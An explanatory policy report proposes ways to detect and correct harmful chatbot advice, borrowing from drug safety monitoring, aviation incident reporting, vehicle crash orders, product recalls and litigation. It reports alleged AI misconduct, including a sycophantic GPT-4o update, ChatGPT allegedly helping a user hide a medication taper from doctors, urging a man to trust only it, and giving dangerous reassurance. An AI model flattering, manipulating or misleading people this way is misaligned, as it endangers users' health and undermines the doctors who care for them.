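A doctor who saw a 65-year-old with arthritis and a heart attack had little reason to suspect the painkiller Vioxx. Judging by the placebo group, about half of the patients who had these problems on Vioxx would have had them anyway. Harm from an overly reassuring chatbot would be just as hard to recognise, because people often see a doctor too late even when they haven't consulted AI. A Yellow Card scheme for chatbots might detect the next case of bromide poisoning, but would probably miss thousands of delayed cancer diagnoses.

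### How Sentinel supplies the denominator

Graham and colleagues found the increased risk by studying about 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan. Its records showed who had received Vioxx and who had later developed serious heart disease. The data ran only to the end of 2001, so the plan's records contained the evidence almost three years before Merck withdrew the drug.

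In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could search such records routinely. The system, called Sentinel, began as a pilot and became fully operational in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own patients' records but arrange them in a common format. When the FDA has a question about a drug, each organisation runs the same program on its own data and sends back summary results, so the FDA doesn't need a central database of patients' files.

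Suppose 200,000 people start a new painkiller and 200,000 similar people start an older one. Within a year, 300 people on the new drug and 150 on the older one go to hospital with a heart attack, which gives rates of 1.5 and 0.75 per 1,000. Yellow Card reports cannot produce such rates. Here, prescription records give the number of people starting each drug and hospital records give the number of heart attacks, so nobody has to suspect the drug or file a report. The comparison can still mislead if doctors gave the new drug to sicker patients, and prescription records can't show whether people took the pills.

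### A chatbot that keeps changing

A Vioxx tablet made in 2004 contained the same drug as one made in 1999, but a chatbot can change overnight. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update in about a week, so even the MHRA's weekly analysis might have run only once while that version was in use.

Version identifiers could serve the same purpose as a drug's batch numbers. Suppose chatbot A's old version has 200 reports, 5 of which involve stopping a medicine, and its new version has 100 reports, 25 of which do. The shares are 2.5% and 25%, so the new version has a PRR of 10 compared with the old one, which strongly suggests that the update caused the problem. This comparison could also detect a fault shared by every company's chatbot, provided that the fault arrived with an update.

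An identifier would have to cover more than the model's name, since a company can change a chatbot's standing instructions, memory or tools without changing the model. Researchers don't always record even basic details about a model. Under CHART, a checklist for studies of chatbots' health advice, studies should report the name and version of each model. According to the completed checklist in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), the study names its models but doesn't give their release or update dates.

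Frequent updates could help investigators when developers A/B test them, because these tests assign users to the old or new version at random. If each report included a version identifier, a regulator could compare the number of reports from two groups of known size. The groups should be about equally willing to complain, so a large difference would be better evidence of a problem than a proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

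### What counts as a dose?

Many side effects get worse as the dose increases, which helps assessors recognise them. Advice has no obvious dose. One sentence about bromide can lead someone to poison themselves, while a delusion may develop over weeks of conversation. Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question can also get different answers, so assessors who know which chatbot they used still know little about what each of them read.

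A saved transcript would be far more informative than a count of messages, because it would show what the user asked, what the chatbot recommended and whether it gave a warning. But *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risks, notes that users may have little access to their conversation records when something goes wrong. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests secure logging that could support a review after harm occurs. A less intrusive option would be a button that saves one conversation with the chatbot's version identifier and lets the user choose whether to send it to a regulator.

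A regulator would also need an agreed way to code transcripts. If three people each code two reports of the same harm, and one uses "stopped antidepressant", another "bad medical advice" and the third "withdrawal symptoms", no code will reach the minimum of 3 cases for a signal. AI has no widely used equivalent of MedDRA, the dictionary of medical terms used to code drug side effects, so agreeing on one should come before any automatic screening.

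### Who would notice and report?

A doctor who prescribes a drug knows the patient is taking it and may connect it with a new symptom. No doctor prescribes a chatbot's advice, so reports would depend on users, who may not realise the advice was wrong, and on doctors, who may not know the patient asked a chatbot. Patients and consumers in Europe directly submitted only about 6 percent of EudraVigilance's reports in 2025, so a scheme that relied on them alone would lack the main source of information used to monitor medicines.

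Clinics could ask patients about AI use to supply some of the information a prescriber would have about a medicine. Even a few questions could help estimate risk without data from a chatbot company. Suppose hospitals ask patients with appendicitis whether they consulted a chatbot before coming in, and 60 of 200 patients with a burst appendix say yes, as do 60 of 400 whose appendix had not burst. The odds of having used a chatbot are 60 to 140 in the first group and 60 to 340 in the second, so they are about 2.4 times as high among patients with a burst appendix.

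This could mean that chatbots persuaded people to wait, or that people already reluctant to go to hospital asked a chatbot instead. Hospitals would learn more by also asking what the chatbot recommended and whether the patient had planned to come in sooner. They should ask everyone with the condition the same questions, to avoid the bias in the Danish psychiatric notes.

### A record of who was exposed

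Sentinel works because a pharmacy records each prescription under the patient's name, but no health record shows who asked a chatbot about chest pain. Even a full list of ChatGPT's users would be a poor denominator, since most of them didn't ask about chest pain in a given week. In their study of suicide and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues define the exposed group more usefully as conversations in which users seek support on that subject.

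Governments could ask companies for such counts. Stein and colleagues suggest requesting the number of users and what they use AI for, such as therapy or medical questions, and compare this to the FDA's monitoring of how people use drugs. Counts by age would be especially useful. The EMA has found that analysing age groups separately improves the detection of drug problems in large databases. Williams and Scurrell argue that AI monitoring should also account for age, because a chatbot's effects on a typical adult are a poor guide to its effects on a teenager or someone over 65.

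These totals would give a rate of reports, but they couldn't connect advice with later illness. To make that connection, users in a random sample who agree to follow-up could also let a company and a health service link their chat histories with their medical records. A study could then compare the later diagnoses of people who received different advice about the same symptom. It would be expensive and would need strong privacy protections, but it is the closest equivalent to Sentinel and the only one of these substitutes likely to detect a small increase in a common illness.

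### How the harm happens

Assessors can ask whether a drug's chemistry could plausibly cause a reaction, but advice acts through a person's decision, and almost any decision can seem plausible afterwards. A report should therefore assess separately whether the chatbot gave the advice, whether the person acted on it, and whether the action caused the injury. A transcript can settle the first question, purchase or pharmacy records may support the second, and ordinary medical assessment can address the third. A single overall rating could hide weak evidence on one question behind strong evidence on the other two, as might happen in the bromism case.

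### The power to withdraw a chatbot

A medicines regulator can act on a signal because the company needs a licence to sell the drug. Companies need no such licence to offer a general-purpose chatbot, though governments do have some power over these systems. Williams and Scurrell describe how advanced models were suspended and redeployed in mid-2026, after AI had proved able to find serious software vulnerabilities. But those decisions were driven by trade policy and disclosures about the models' capabilities, not by injuries to users, and no independent body was in a position to challenge them.

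Withdrawing a whole chatbot because of its advice on one drug would also be disproportionate, since people use it for thousands of other purposes. The milder steps that regulators take with medicines are a better model. A regulator could require the company to add a warning, have the chatbot ask about current medicines before it discusses stopping one, suspend its advice on a particular drug, or restore an earlier version. Once OpenAI began reversing its GPT-4o update, the process took about 24 hours, so a company can correct a chatbot far faster than a drug maker can recall tablets from pharmacies and homes.

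## What could be borrowed from aviation, road vehicles and consumer products?

A company can restore an earlier version of a chatbot within a day, but only after someone admits that the current one is faulty. Admitting a fault can get an employee fired and a company sued, so both have reasons to keep quiet. American aviation authorities encourage people to speak up by protecting them from punishment. The regulators of cars and household products instead fine companies that report late or not at all.

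### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

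The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that people would not trust a reporting scheme run by an agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

Suppose a pilot descends too early, notices and climbs back. She can send NASA a report, with her name and contact details on a separate strip. An analyst removes anything in the report that could identify her, and NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as proof that she reported.

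Federal rules bar the FAA from using a pilot's report to NASA against her. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if she reported within 10 days, the mistake was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot is unqualified or incompetent. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

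When a report suggests a wider hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it, such as an airport or the FAA, but it can't order anyone to act. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. It also publishes selected reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

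A scheme this popular needs enough staff to read the reports it receives. In an older interview with InvestigateWest, the system's director said that experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20 percent, because funding had not grown with the number of reports.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how safe flying is. NASA called a surge in ASRS reports in 2023 a sign of a "healthy safety culture" (AVweb, *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*). When reports to a separate industry programme fell in 2025, its organisers suggested that safety might have improved or that employees might have stopped taking part (AIN, 2025).

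### Staff who notice faults in AI advice

Employees of AI companies sometimes notice problems that people outside never hear about. OpenAI's testers felt the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was slightly off, and the company released it anyway. Something similar seems to have happened at Tesla. Former workers who labelled driving videos told Reuters they had seen cars nearly hit children, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). American crash-reporting rules don't cover near misses like these.

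*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm from AI. An aviation-style scheme would add a confidential way for people to report a fault they have seen without publicly accusing their employer.

The FAA's incentive would not work on AI testers, because pilots report partly to keep their licences and testers have no licence to lose. Testers are more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so the law would have to protect them from both.

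Removing names from reports would protect AI staff less than it protects pilots, because perhaps six people saw a particular test result, while thousands of pilots may have flown a particular approach. An analyst could reduce the risk that someone will be identified by leaving out the company and describing only the fault, such as a chatbot telling people to stop a medicine when they mention a side effect. Every company could then test its own chatbot for that fault, much as TWA could have warned its crews about the approach to Dulles.

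### Crash reports from rival companies

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies, currently 106, to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* does all the driving under certain conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A *Level 2 driver-assistance system* steers and controls speed while a person supervises, as in Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

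NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a serious crash if the driving automation system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system caused the crash. The reporting period starts when the company receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A company that fails to report can face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

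NHTSA has amended the order three times. In 2023 it introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, as Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. The latest changes took effect in June 2025:

| What happened | Previous deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
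| Airbag deployment, or a tow-away (now only for automated driving systems) | 5 days | 5 days |
| Minor crash involving an automated driving system | The following month | The following month, but only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |
| No crashes that month | A monthly report saying so | No report |

The reports have exposed at least one possible defect. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four reported crashes in glare, fog or other poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such incidents, one of them fatal, and upgraded the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) notes that the system often gave no warning until immediately before the crash.

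In the same investigation, Tesla did not report the fatal November 2023 crash until the following June. It began developing a software update the day after filing the report. NHTSA is also auditing Tesla because many of its reports arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a data-collection problem that it says it has fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

### Why crash counts mislead

A law firm's analysis of 3,979 crashes reported under the earlier rules found that 54 percent involved a Tesla and 10 percent a Waymo (Kelley Blue Book). These figures don't show which cars are safer, because NHTSA doesn't collect the number of vehicles or the miles they drive. A company with a large fleet can have many crashes and still have a low crash rate.

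Companies also differ in how many crashes they hear about. Some cars send data to their maker almost immediately after a crash, while makers of other cars may learn of a crash only if the owner calls. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may therefore report more crashes.

Mileage data make it possible to compare crash rates properly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) calculated rates for Waymo because it was the only company whose mileage was available. Waymo's vehicles had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. This was 68 percent below the rate for human drivers in the same places, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The researchers first had to exclude most of the crashes in NHTSA's files, because only 22 percent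 of the 736 they examined would probably have led to a police report (Carrier Management, 2026).

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that companies also fill in the same form differently. When nobody was in the driver's seat, Waymo entered "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "Remote". A researcher who counted only "None" as driverless would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Tow-aways are also an unreliable measure of severity, because robotaxi companies tow cars that can't restart their software even if the damage is slight. About half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, which lowers the injury count without making the driving safer.

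NHTSA says the order is an early-warning system and was not designed to compare companies. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it declined requests to collect mileage or near misses because of the extra work for companies. Senators Markey and Blumenthal object that Tesla publicly cites its own safety statistics, which NHTSA lacks the data to check. NHTSA's approach is reasonable for finding defects, since four crashes were enough to start the Tesla investigation. But it leaves the public with crash counts that look like a ranking of companies.

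### An equivalent order for chatbots

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same problem affects other AI systems. Companies could supply the missing denominator more easily for chatbots, because they already have usage figures.

A chatbot order could also borrow NHTSA's rule about allegations. It could give companies five days to report any allegation that someone had died or gone to hospital after following their chatbot's advice. Unlike the EU's duty, this one wouldn't depend on how likely it was that the advice had caused the harm, so a company would gain nothing by not searching its records.

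The 30-second rule has no good equivalent for AI advice. A driving error usually causes a crash at once, but the man who replaced his table salt with bromide ate it for three months before he went to hospital. Any fixed period would either miss cases like his or include huge numbers of people who fell ill for other reasons.

Regulators would also need to know how each company learns of harm. Suppose two chatbots have the same number of users and each injures 100 people. One company makes it easy to complain and hears about 40 of the injuries, while the other has no complaint form and hears about 5. The first company's reported rate would be eight times as high, and publishing the two rates without explanation would reward the second company for having no complaint form.

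### Hazards in consumer products

American makers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product could seriously injure someone. If they aren't sure whether the information is reportable, they can normally take up to 10 business days to investigate, and they must report even if they haven't found the cause (Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting*, 2026). CPSC staff advise companies to report when in doubt.

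Beveridge & Diamond's *CPSC Compliance* explains that a company's deadline for reporting a consumer product hazard can start when an ordinary employee receives the information, if that person should be able to recognise its importance. Under a similar rule for chatbots, the company's deadline could start when a support worker reads a credible complaint about a poisoning. The consumer product reporting duty also covers retailers, so a similar rule could apply to a bank or clinic that deploys another company's model.

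Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$11.5 million penalty for product safety violations* describes a company that received more than 150 reports of a dangerous defect over more than a year before it told the CPSC, even though it had a product safety compliance programme throughout. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) gives the maximum penalty for a related series of violations as $17.15 million, so the company was fined about two-thirds of the maximum. That maximum might not deter the largest AI companies.

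Consumers can also report products on SaferProducts.gov, a public database. The CPSC sends each eligible report to the company and usually publishes it about two weeks later, along with any reply the company wants published. A company therefore can't keep a run of complaints secret. Chatbot complaints would need more editing before publication than product complaints do, because transcripts may include private details such as someone's debts or depression.

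Any reporting duty depends on a regulator that can act on the reports. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has lost its quorum, the minimum number of commissioners it needs to make decisions. The last two commissioners voted to give almost all of its powers to the chairman before one of them resigned in August 2025, and as of April 2026 no court had ruled on whether the transfer was legal (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

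### What a recall would mean for a hosted chatbot

Companies can recall a product by repairing it where it is instead of having it sent back, and carmakers often do this with a software update that owners download. NHTSA tracks these updates as recalls, with a public record of each.

Waymo's response to a fault in 2026 is the closest parallel to recalling a hosted chatbot. After its robotaxis drove through construction zones at speed, the company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026). Waymo operates the cars, so it could stop the dangerous driving without waiting for thousands of owners to respond.

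A chatbot company could similarly restrict what its chatbot says on a subject where its advice is faulty. For instance, the chatbot could refuse to suggest chemical substitutes for food until the company fixes the fault. The company could also roll the model back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A rollback works only if the earlier version didn't have the fault, and it may bring back problems that the update had fixed. It may also not reach businesses that have chosen to stay on a particular version of the model, so the company would need to contact them separately.

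Neither step helps people who have already received the advice, so a recall should also notify past users. This is easier for a chatbot company than for a toaster maker, which may not know who bought its toasters.

Suppose 2,000 people received the bromide advice. The company searches its stored conversations and finds 1,600 of them, along with 400 people who were asking about swimming pools or chemistry homework. Messaging everyone it found would send 400 unnecessary warnings, which would do little harm. The 400 recipients it missed might have deleted their chats or used the chatbot without an account, and only a public announcement could reach them.

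The notice could expose private information. A message about HIV medicine could appear on a shared family phone, so the notice should ask the user to open the app without mentioning the subject. A company that deletes conversations quickly can warn fewer people. If the advice came through a bank's or clinic's chatbot, the bank or clinic would have to send the notice, because the model's provider may not know who the customers are.

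Regulators would also need evidence that the correction worked. Tesla found that its update might have affected only three of the nine poor-visibility incidents, and in March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. A chatbot company could publish the date of the correction, the versions it covers and the results of repeating the questions that exposed the fault.

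### Models that people have downloaded

Some companies publish a model's weights so that anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The publisher can't remove those copies or see what advice they give.

| Action | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the faulty version | The company can switch most users at once | The publisher can release a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it |
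| Restrict a subject | The company can do it centrally | Each app that uses the model has to do it |
| Warn people already advised | The company can search its records | Only an app that kept its own records can |

A recall of downloaded weights would mostly be a warning. The publisher could take down the faulty version, ask download sites to mark it as unsafe and explain the fault. It could also invite people to register for safety notices when they download a model, though many would not. Other developers may have built modified versions with the same fault, and they would need to test and correct those themselves.

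Many people use downloadable models through an app, and the app's operator can recall a faulty model. Requiring operators to follow safety notices would therefore protect most of these users, but not people who run a model themselves at home. The publisher can't recall those copies, so it has a stronger reason to test for dangerous advice before release.

### Sheltered negligence and defensive paperwork

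Confidential reporting could let careless people escape punishment. The FAA limits this risk by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents from the protection, and by keeping its power to investigate with other evidence. It is hard to measure whether the protection prevents more deaths than it causes. NASA says nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, but it credits the reports with contributing to specific changes, including a 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

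For AI, lawmakers could protect the employee who reports a fault without protecting the company. Otherwise, a company could have someone report every known problem and then claim immunity when users are hurt.

Compulsory reporting can produce useless paperwork, as NHTSA's experience shows. Several companies often had to report the same crash, and these duplicates had little value and sometimes confused investigators. To meet the one-day deadline, companies needed staff on call at weekends, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA estimates in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that its changes and other savings cut the annual work from 31,319 hours to 19,208, or about two hours per report. Each report still takes about 20 minutes of a lawyer's time.

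Companies can also meet the reporting duty while revealing very little. Jang found that in at least 18 percent of crashes where the form recorded an airbag deployment, the company's written description did not mention it. The senators say Tesla routinely has crash details withheld from the public as confidential business information. *Rise of the machines*, the insurance institute's study, concludes that reading and coding these descriptions by hand will become unsustainable as crashes increase.

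These problems are a reason to ask for less text and more data. A report about bad advice could begin with the model version, the date, the subject, the alleged injury and the number of other users who received a similar answer.

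## Which advice has no overseer, and what has been proposed?

A report about bad advice is useful only if it reaches someone who can order a correction. Health and financial regulators can order corrections to symptom apps and robo-advisers. For most AI advice about legal disputes, voting, official rules and relationships, nobody has a comparable role. People who are harmed can sometimes sue, but regulators don't learn from a lawsuit how many others got the same answer.

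### Legal advice

In 2023 Felicity Harber, a British taxpayer, appealed without a lawyer against a penalty of £3,265 for failing to tell the tax authority that she owed capital gains tax. She gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had won, to show that she had a reasonable excuse. Neither the tax authority nor the tribunal could find the decisions, and the tribunal concluded that an AI system such as ChatGPT had invented them. Harber said a friend in a solicitor's office had given them to her. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known they were fake, but she lost the appeal.

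The error came to light because Harber had an opponent with a reason to check her cases. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she has missed the deadline to reclaim her deposit, and she gives up, her landlord benefits from the mistake and has no reason to point it out.

The tribunal could disregard the fake cases, but it had no power over the company whose system produced them, and it never established which system that was. In England and Wales, anyone can give general legal advice. Only certain activities, such as conducting a lawsuit for someone else, require authorisation. Regulators do supervise law firms that use AI. In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised one such firm, Garfield.Law, which is built around an AI system for recovering small debts.

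In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against false advertising. It accused DoNotPay, which advertised its subscription service as a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. An order finalised in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming without evidence that its service performs as well as a human lawyer. The FTC has much less to object to in a general-purpose chatbot that never claims to be a lawyer, even if the chatbot's legal advice is worse.

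### Voting advice

Eight days before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority published a test of voting advice from four well-known chatbots (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). It compared them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that match voters with parties. The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 percent of cases, and in over 80 percent for one chatbot.

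The University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that other parties rarely appeared, even when a test voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. If the test had used equal numbers of voters for each of the ten parties the university names, any two parties combined should have come first about 20 percent of the time.

The authority blamed the bias on the way chatbots work and did not think it was deliberate, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a similar result in Denmark, where all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. The chatbots in the Danish study leaned towards the centre or left, while those in the Dutch test also favoured a far-right party, so a correction that works in one country may not work in another.

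Neither test measured how people voted. D66 later won the Dutch election even though the chatbots seldom recommended it, but they could still have moved a small share of voters without anyone noticing. A voter who gets a poor match suffers no injury and probably never finds out, so outside testing is the only practical way to detect the fault.

Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the Dutch data protection authority urged voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on companies to prevent it. The request wasn't binding. The authority can fine companies that mishandle personal data, but data protection law doesn't directly require voting advice to be balanced. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems generally won't cover voting advice from a general-purpose chatbot either.

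### Official advice

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation, reported that the chatbot had told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and shops that they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York.

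The chatbot's advice posed the greatest risk to people who weren't using it. A restaurant owner who followed its advice about tips would have made money, and the waiters who lost it would not have known a chatbot was involved. A scheme that accepted complaints only from users would miss this kind of harm.

An organisation that can correct its own chatbot may still need someone outside to make it do so. New York was unusually well placed to correct the advice because it ran the chatbot and wrote many of the rules that the chatbot got wrong. The city strengthened its warnings but kept the chatbot online, and then-mayor Eric Adams defended it as a pilot that would improve. In January 2026, 22 months after the first report, The Markup reported that his successor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down, largely to save money.

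### Relationships and daily life

People don't need a licence to advise a friend to leave a partner, so no professional regulator has rules that could extend to a chatbot giving the same advice. Yet Sharma and colleagues found potential for disempowerment more often in Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in those about health.

The most serious allegations concern a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT told the son his mother was watching him and that he could trust nobody except ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits.

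Ordinary relationship advice is harder to judge because there is often no correct answer. Testers could still check whether a chatbot is fair by describing the same quarrel to it twice, once from each partner's point of view. If the chatbot tells both partners that they are right and should leave, its advice is faulty whoever is to blame.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC can demand such information without first proving that a company broke the law. It could use the same power to ask about adults' relationships.

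### The 2026 lawsuits over medical advice

In July 2026, Scott Winters sued OpenAI in San Francisco over health advice from GPT-4o. According to Quartz (2026), The New York Times described the case as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot's health advice directly harmed someone who had asked it medical questions. OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over a drug overdose.

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT told Winters to rest in a recliner and said his dizzy spells would be serious only after eight to ten more episodes. A couple of weeks later, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT allegedly called it "not something dangerous". Hours after that, on 13 July 2025, he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors said were probably caused by immobility.

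The complaint also says that in October 2024 ChatGPT answered a question about numbness in Winters' thigh with advice on when to see a doctor, but that such reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer. OpenAI could check its logs to see whether this happened to other users.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. It added that newer versions are better at recognising when someone needs a doctor.

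In October the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, also sued. Before job interviews, she had worried that her medicine was affecting her English. *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell a doctor"), an article on the Israeli news site ynet (גואטה, 2026), reports the parents' allegation that GPT-4o gave her a plan to go from 400 milligrams a day to none in 25 days. They also allege that ChatGPT helped her hide the plan from her doctors. OpenAI said she had used a version that is no longer available, and that it had since improved ChatGPT's responses in sensitive and urgent situations.

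Wan died in February 2026. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) cites the family's lawyers as saying that the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. About one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies this way each year, including some who take their medicine. Stopping treatment quickly can cause seizures, which makes the parents' account plausible, but *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that no court has tested their account.

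Two other lawsuits concern advice about drugs. The family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a herbal drug (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). OpenAI again said the version involved was no longer available. David Rosenthal, who went to hospital with mental health problems, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026)).

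### What courts can uncover

American courts can require a company to hand over internal documents and its employees to testify under oath, a process called *discovery*. In the Winters case, discovery could produce the full conversations, the exact model versions and any earlier complaints about similar advice. It could also test the lawsuit's allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of safety work on GPT-4o into days.

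A court can order a company to produce a large sample of its users' conversations. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A random sample of that size would contain about 20 examples of a fault that affects one conversation in a million. But the publishers wanted to search the sample for copied articles, so nobody in the case had a reason to check it for bad advice.

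Judges can also order changes. Winters wants OpenAI to suspend its health products until independent auditors find them safe. He also wants the court to order GPT-4o destroyed. That would protect future users from the model, but it would also prevent investigators from asking it his questions again.

Courts act late, however. Winters sued a year after his injury, and a trial could be years away. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle Vioxx lawsuits, three years after withdrawing the drug. Documents from those lawsuits let researchers show in 2008 that Merck's staff had drafted studies later published under academics' names, but this evidence came too late to protect anyone who had taken Vioxx.

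Many cases never produce a public finding. In May 2025 a Florida judge let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle with her in January 2026, before a trial could establish what had happened.

Small losses seldom reach court. One exception involved Jake Moffatt, who asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares after a death in the family and got the wrong answer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded him about C$812. Moffatt had a screenshot and a receipt. The tribunal had no reason to ask how many other passengers had received the same answer, though a regulator would have wanted to know that first.

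Governments can sue on behalf of a larger group. Realtid, the Swedish news site that published Colliander's article, reports that eight American states are suing OpenAI, accusing it of lying to parents. But even a government usually needs evidence of harm before it sues, and a reporting duty would help provide that evidence.

### Is a chatbot a product?

eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports that the Nelson family wants the court to treat ChatGPT as a product with a defective design and inadequate warnings. The family wants this because people injured by a defective product often don't have to prove that its maker was careless. American courts have not settled whether to treat a chatbot's replies as a product.

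The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, a court can presume the defect or the link once the person shows that it is likely. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

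The directive doesn't fully settle whether it covers advice, because its introductory text says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of the correct two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court ruled under the old directive that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that its chatbot's answer is information too. An injured user could respond that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer. That argument is stronger if the software gives similarly dangerous answers to many people.

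The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses. Someone like the man who ate bromide might have a claim, but a tenant who missed a deadline or a saver who paid excessive charges would not.

Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product mainly as goods or electricity, so it probably doesn't cover an online chatbot. Newer British product safety legislation covers physical products, including the software inside them. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing the 1987 Act in 2025. For now, someone harmed by a chatbot's advice would probably have to prove negligence, although a paying subscriber may also have rights under consumer law.

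### Proposals for general reporting

Several researchers want governments to collect reports of harm from AI, whatever the subject. The most detailed proposal is in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 conference paper from Stanford University by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, which examines 11 existing reporting systems. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and other companies could voluntarily report anything else. A central office would pass each report to the agency with expertise in its subject.

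| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Companies above a threshold, which could depend on computing power or number of users | A government reporting system | Existing regulators' powers, with new ones where a review finds gaps |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Developers for severe events; anyone else voluntarily | A central office that forwards reports | The powers of the agency that receives the report |
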